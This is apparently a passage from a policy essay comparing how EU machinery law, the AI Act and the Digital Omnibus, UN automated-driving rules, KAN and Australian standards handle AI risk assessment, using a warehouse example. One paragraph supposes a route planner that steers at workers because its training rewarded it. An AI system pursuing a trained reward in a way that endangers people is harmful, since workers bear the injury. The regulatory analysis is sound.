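The regulation has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer must include in its risk assessment the hazards it can foresee, at the time of sale, from the way it intends the behaviour to evolve. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. Data on safety-related decisions must be available for a year. The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment, and the machine may not change its own rules, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard. For example, a robot may learn a faster route only if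 the route does not take it dangerously close to workers. These rules come close to legally requiring manufacturers to write safety constraints before learning starts.

Neither Article 3 nor the definitions in Annex III explain "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a robot that learns in the aisles, but it may not cover a detector that a supplier trains in an office and installs as a fixed program, even though the detector's behaviour also comes from machine learning. This matters because Annex I, Part A lists self-evolving safety components that use machine learning, and the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that third-party assessment is compulsory for that list. If the detector falls outside it, Part B still lists devices that detect people, but the manufacturer may be able to assess those itself if it follows harmonised standards, the European standards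 that give products a presumption of conformity with the law.

Retraining raises a similar problem. Under Article 3(16), a "substantial modification" is one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or raises a risk, and that calls for certain new protective measures. A monthly update that the manufacturer planned would not qualify, even if it made the detector worse. The manufacturer must still keep its products in conformity, but the regulation has nothing as specific as the FDA's advance plan for setting the tests each update must pass.

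### The AI Act: a process for the whole life of a system

Article 9 of the AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. They must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them under intended use and foreseeable misuse, and update the evaluation with what they learn after the system is on the market. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes this judgment, so in practice the provider usually does.

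The EU AI Act comes closest to setting an early deadline in Article 9(8), which requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Here "prior" means before testing, which can be long after design. A provider could still choose a threshold it already knew its system would meet, and an outsider would need the development records to notice.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. They apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include employment, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For AI in regulated products, including medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

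The warehouse falls under both dates. Its scheduling software is probably a high-risk employment system if it assigns work according to each person's past performance. If it gives everyone the same rate, it may fall outside the definition, although that rate could cause more shoulder injuries. The detector is part of a machine, and the Omnibus has moved machinery to a separate list (Section B of Annex I), so most of the AI Act no longer applies to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide that reproduces the text, describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped.

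From January 2027 to August 2028, the machinery rules may therefore apply without these additions. Annex III already contains the limits on self-evolving behaviour, but machinery law does not yet have an equivalent to the AI Act's requirement that training data be relevant and sufficiently representative. An assessor who finds no images of kneeling workers in the training data would have to base an objection on the general risk assessment.

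The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. Recital 7 excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as "performance optimisation" from the first category. The route planner fits that exclusion because engineers trained it to deliver more parcels per hour. If it steers at workers because they step aside, the manufacturer could argue that it has not failed or malfunctioned, since it is doing what its training rewarded, but a court might well call that behaviour a failure.

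Aviation keeps its own regulatory system, and aviation authorities still assess the aircraft. The Omnibus adds a paragraph to seven articles of the EU's civil aviation law, requiring the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain rules.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting prEN 18228, a harmonised standard on AI risk management. It was not ready by the original dates, and recital 40 of the Omnibus gives the late standards as one reason for the delay. Because of the presumption of conformity, a weak standard would in effect weaken Article 9.

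KAN is a German commission through which employers, employees, government and accident insurers agree positions on workplace safety standards. Its *Standardization of AI* (2025) calls for AI risk management to follow EN ISO 12100, the standard for assessing risks from machinery, and explicitly not ISO 31000, a general standard for managing an organisation's risks. An organisation may accept a risk because it hopes to gain something, but a worker in a robot's path can only lose. A company that treated the worker's risk as its own could record a likely injury as a modest legal cost and conclude that the risk was acceptable.

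### Driverless vehicles: a safety case before approval

Carmakers that follow ISO 26262 write safety goals at the concept stage, but the UN rules for driverless vehicles focus on what a manufacturer can demonstrate. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer must submit a safety case. The authority reviews the case and audits whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report significant safety events.

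Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems* quotes the draft as requiring systems to be "free from unreasonable safety risk" and at least as good as a competent and careful human driver. This resembles Britain's "careful and competent" driver standard. The manufacturer has to turn the requirement into figures, but can choose them after the vehicle is built. In the session records collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative says the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

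This approach has advantages over fixed tests. Developers would soon train their systems to pass on a fixed test track, and no list of tests could include every street where a school bus might stop. But the approach also makes the outcome depend on the reviewer's skill in noticing scenarios that the manufacturer left out. The management system provides some protection earlier in the project, because UN News (2026) reports that audits of it must cover the vehicle's full life cycle. An auditor could ask when the company set its acceptance criteria, though the published accounts do not describe a duty to set them before design.

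The World Forum voted for the binding version, draft Regulation 185, in June, but the vote did not bring it into force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object within six months, by the end of January 2027. A parallel text for countries such as the United States, China and Canada is a template that each may adopt or ignore. Inside Global Tech noted in May that the US had no federal safety rule specific to automated driving. European Union type-approval rules already require manufacturers to document that a fully automated vehicle is free of unreasonable safety risks.

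### Whose job is the worn shoulder?

Section 1.1.6 of the machinery rules requires the manufacturer to reduce the operator's fatigue and "physical and psychological stress" to the minimum possible under the intended conditions of use. The manufacturer must also allow for differences in operators' strength and stamina, and avoid "a machine-determined work rate". If this section covered the warehouse's pickers, the software's control of their pace would be hard to defend.

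But an "operator" is someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. A picker who walks the same aisles as the robots does none of these things. Someone could argue that the pickers and robots work as one system under the same software. That would fit the facts of the warehouse, but the definition only weakly supports it. The robot's manufacturer may reasonably answer that it sold a vehicle and the employer chose the pace.

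European law largely follows that division. KAN distinguishes product safety from health at work. Manufacturers are responsible for the first under fully harmonised rules, and employers are responsible for the second under minimum requirements that member states can exceed. KAN wants AI standards to concentrate on providers and leave the workplace mainly to existing law. A supplier can therefore comply with every product standard without stating a limit on picking.

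The employer's duties come from Directive 89/391/EEC (1989), the EU's basic law on safety and health at work. Article 6 requires employers to adapt work to the individual, in particular to ease work done at a predetermined rate and reduce its effect on health. They must also consult workers or their representatives on the "planning and introduction of new technologies" and how these affect safety and health. Of the European rules here, this consultation duty gives the people at risk the clearest say while a project can still change. It does not require the employer to follow their advice, and the directive sets no limit on the number of items per hour.

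KAN also asks for protection against bad outputs from AI that performs safety functions. It must be possible to show that an incorrect decision by an AI component cannot make the whole product unsafe, and the system must switch to a safe state if the overall risk becomes too high. KAN concedes that established methods cannot yet evaluate every kind of AI. Its paper is advice to standards committees and does not bind employers or manufacturers.

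Australia's government has comparable rules for its own agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 11*, part of a technical standard for AI, requires agencies to analyse and assess harms (criterion 38) and to build in ways to prevent, detect and intervene in them (criterion 39). It recommends functional safety standards as a framework for the analysis. The listed measures include redundancy, manual override and automatic recovery to a safe state. The standard's next statement covers defining success criteria. This order is sensible because an agency that knows the harms can include them in its definition of success. Statement 11 itself does not set an acceptable level of harm or specify who should. It could apply to software that decides who receives a benefit, where a wrong refusal might harm someone's health without any physical fault.

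### How the rules compare

| Rules | Who sets the acceptable risk? | Do they name health beside safety? | Can anyone enforce the timing? | Who else reviews the requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The regulator, for each class of outcome | No; the crew's workload counts because it affects the flight | Largely, through contact with the authority during the project | The aviation authority, which can delegate checks to the manufacturer's staff |
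| US medical devices | The manufacturer, but the FDA can refuse the device | Yes | Yes, from records of approved design inputs | The FDA, for devices that need its permission |
| Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer, which must minimise risk | Yes, including fatigue and stress | Weakly, from documents completed before sale | An independent body, for self-evolving safety functions |
| AI Act, Article 9 | The provider | Yes, and fundamental rights | Only that thresholds must precede tests | Often nobody |
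| UN draft Regulation 185 | Governments set the driver standard; the manufacturer supplies the figures | No | Only that the safety case must precede approval | The approval authority |
| KAN | It refers to the levels in functional safety standards | Yes | No | It does not propose a reviewer |
| Digital Transformation Agency, Statement 11 | It does not say | It covers "harms" in general | It names no penalty | It does not require one |

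As the last column shows, the warehouse's scheduling software would probably get no outside examination, although it could slowly injure far more people than the detector. Oddly, an independent body may have to examine the detector, which could cause a collision. Recital 43 of the Omnibus confirms that, among the uses in the AI Act's Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an assessment body. Providers of employment software check their own systems. Employers have to tell workers before using such a system, but this doesn't involve a review of it.

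Rules about when to assess risks are hard to enforce because most authorities get involved late. A manufacturer can write its risk assessment in the final week, call it the first step, and give an inspector an orderly file. A regulator is likely to notice only if it follows the project or can demand dated development records. A buyer can enforce the timing better through a contract. The warehouse's owner, for example, could refuse to pay for any design work until the safety engineer and the workers' representative have signed the goals and constraints.

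Nobody can yet say how well the newest rules work, because none has an enforcement record. The main duties of the Machinery Regulation start in January 2027, Article 9 applies from December 2027, and UN Regulation 185 was still open to objections after its notification in July 2026. The Machinery Regulation leaves penalties to member states, which had until 20 October 2026 to notify the Commission of them. Its Article 50 allows criminal penalties for serious breaches, but even severe penalties deter few people if inspectors can't tell when the file was written.

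### Burden and overlap

Manufacturers complained that they would have to assess the same machine under two laws. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026) reports that Germany and companies including Siemens and ASML lobbied intensively, and that Chancellor Friedrich Merz personally pressed for an exemption. A wiki is weak evidence of who persuaded whom, but EU legislators accepted much of the complaint in the Omnibus itself. Recital 42 says that applying both laws to machinery "might lead to overlaps", and recital 2 says that late standards and late national arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected, though neither estimates the cost.

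The legislators responded partly by arguing, in Recital 37, that the AI Act complements product law without duplicating it, because it deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. Companies may include the AI assessment in their existing risk process, and the Commission must publish guidance on this by 1 August 2027. For products that stay under both laws, such as medical devices, the Commission must also specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties can be limited because the product law protects people at least as well.

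For machinery, the legislators made a larger concession. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an explanation from a French occupational risk body, concludes that a manufacturer will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. This is reasonable if the Commission writes the replacement requirements well, because one file that links the detector's training images to the braking distance is more useful than two that each cover half of the problem. The arrangement fits awkwardly with KAN's advice that sector committees should wait for general AI standards and build on them, but the Omnibus reduces the conflict by letting manufacturers rely on the AI Act's standards until the machinery sector has its own.

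The duties for scheduling software would have applied from August 2026 but now start sixteen months later, mainly because the standards and authorities were not ready. Overlap does not explain this delay, since scheduling software has no product law of its own. The first steps of Article 9, identifying foreseeable harms and judging how serious they are, do not depend on a new standard. Taylor Wessing (2026) makes the same point about machinery, where manufacturers still have to assess risks using current technical standards and the state of science until harmonised standards appear. An employer that plans to let software set the pace of work can assess the risks in the same way, and the 1989 directive already requires it to consult its workers.
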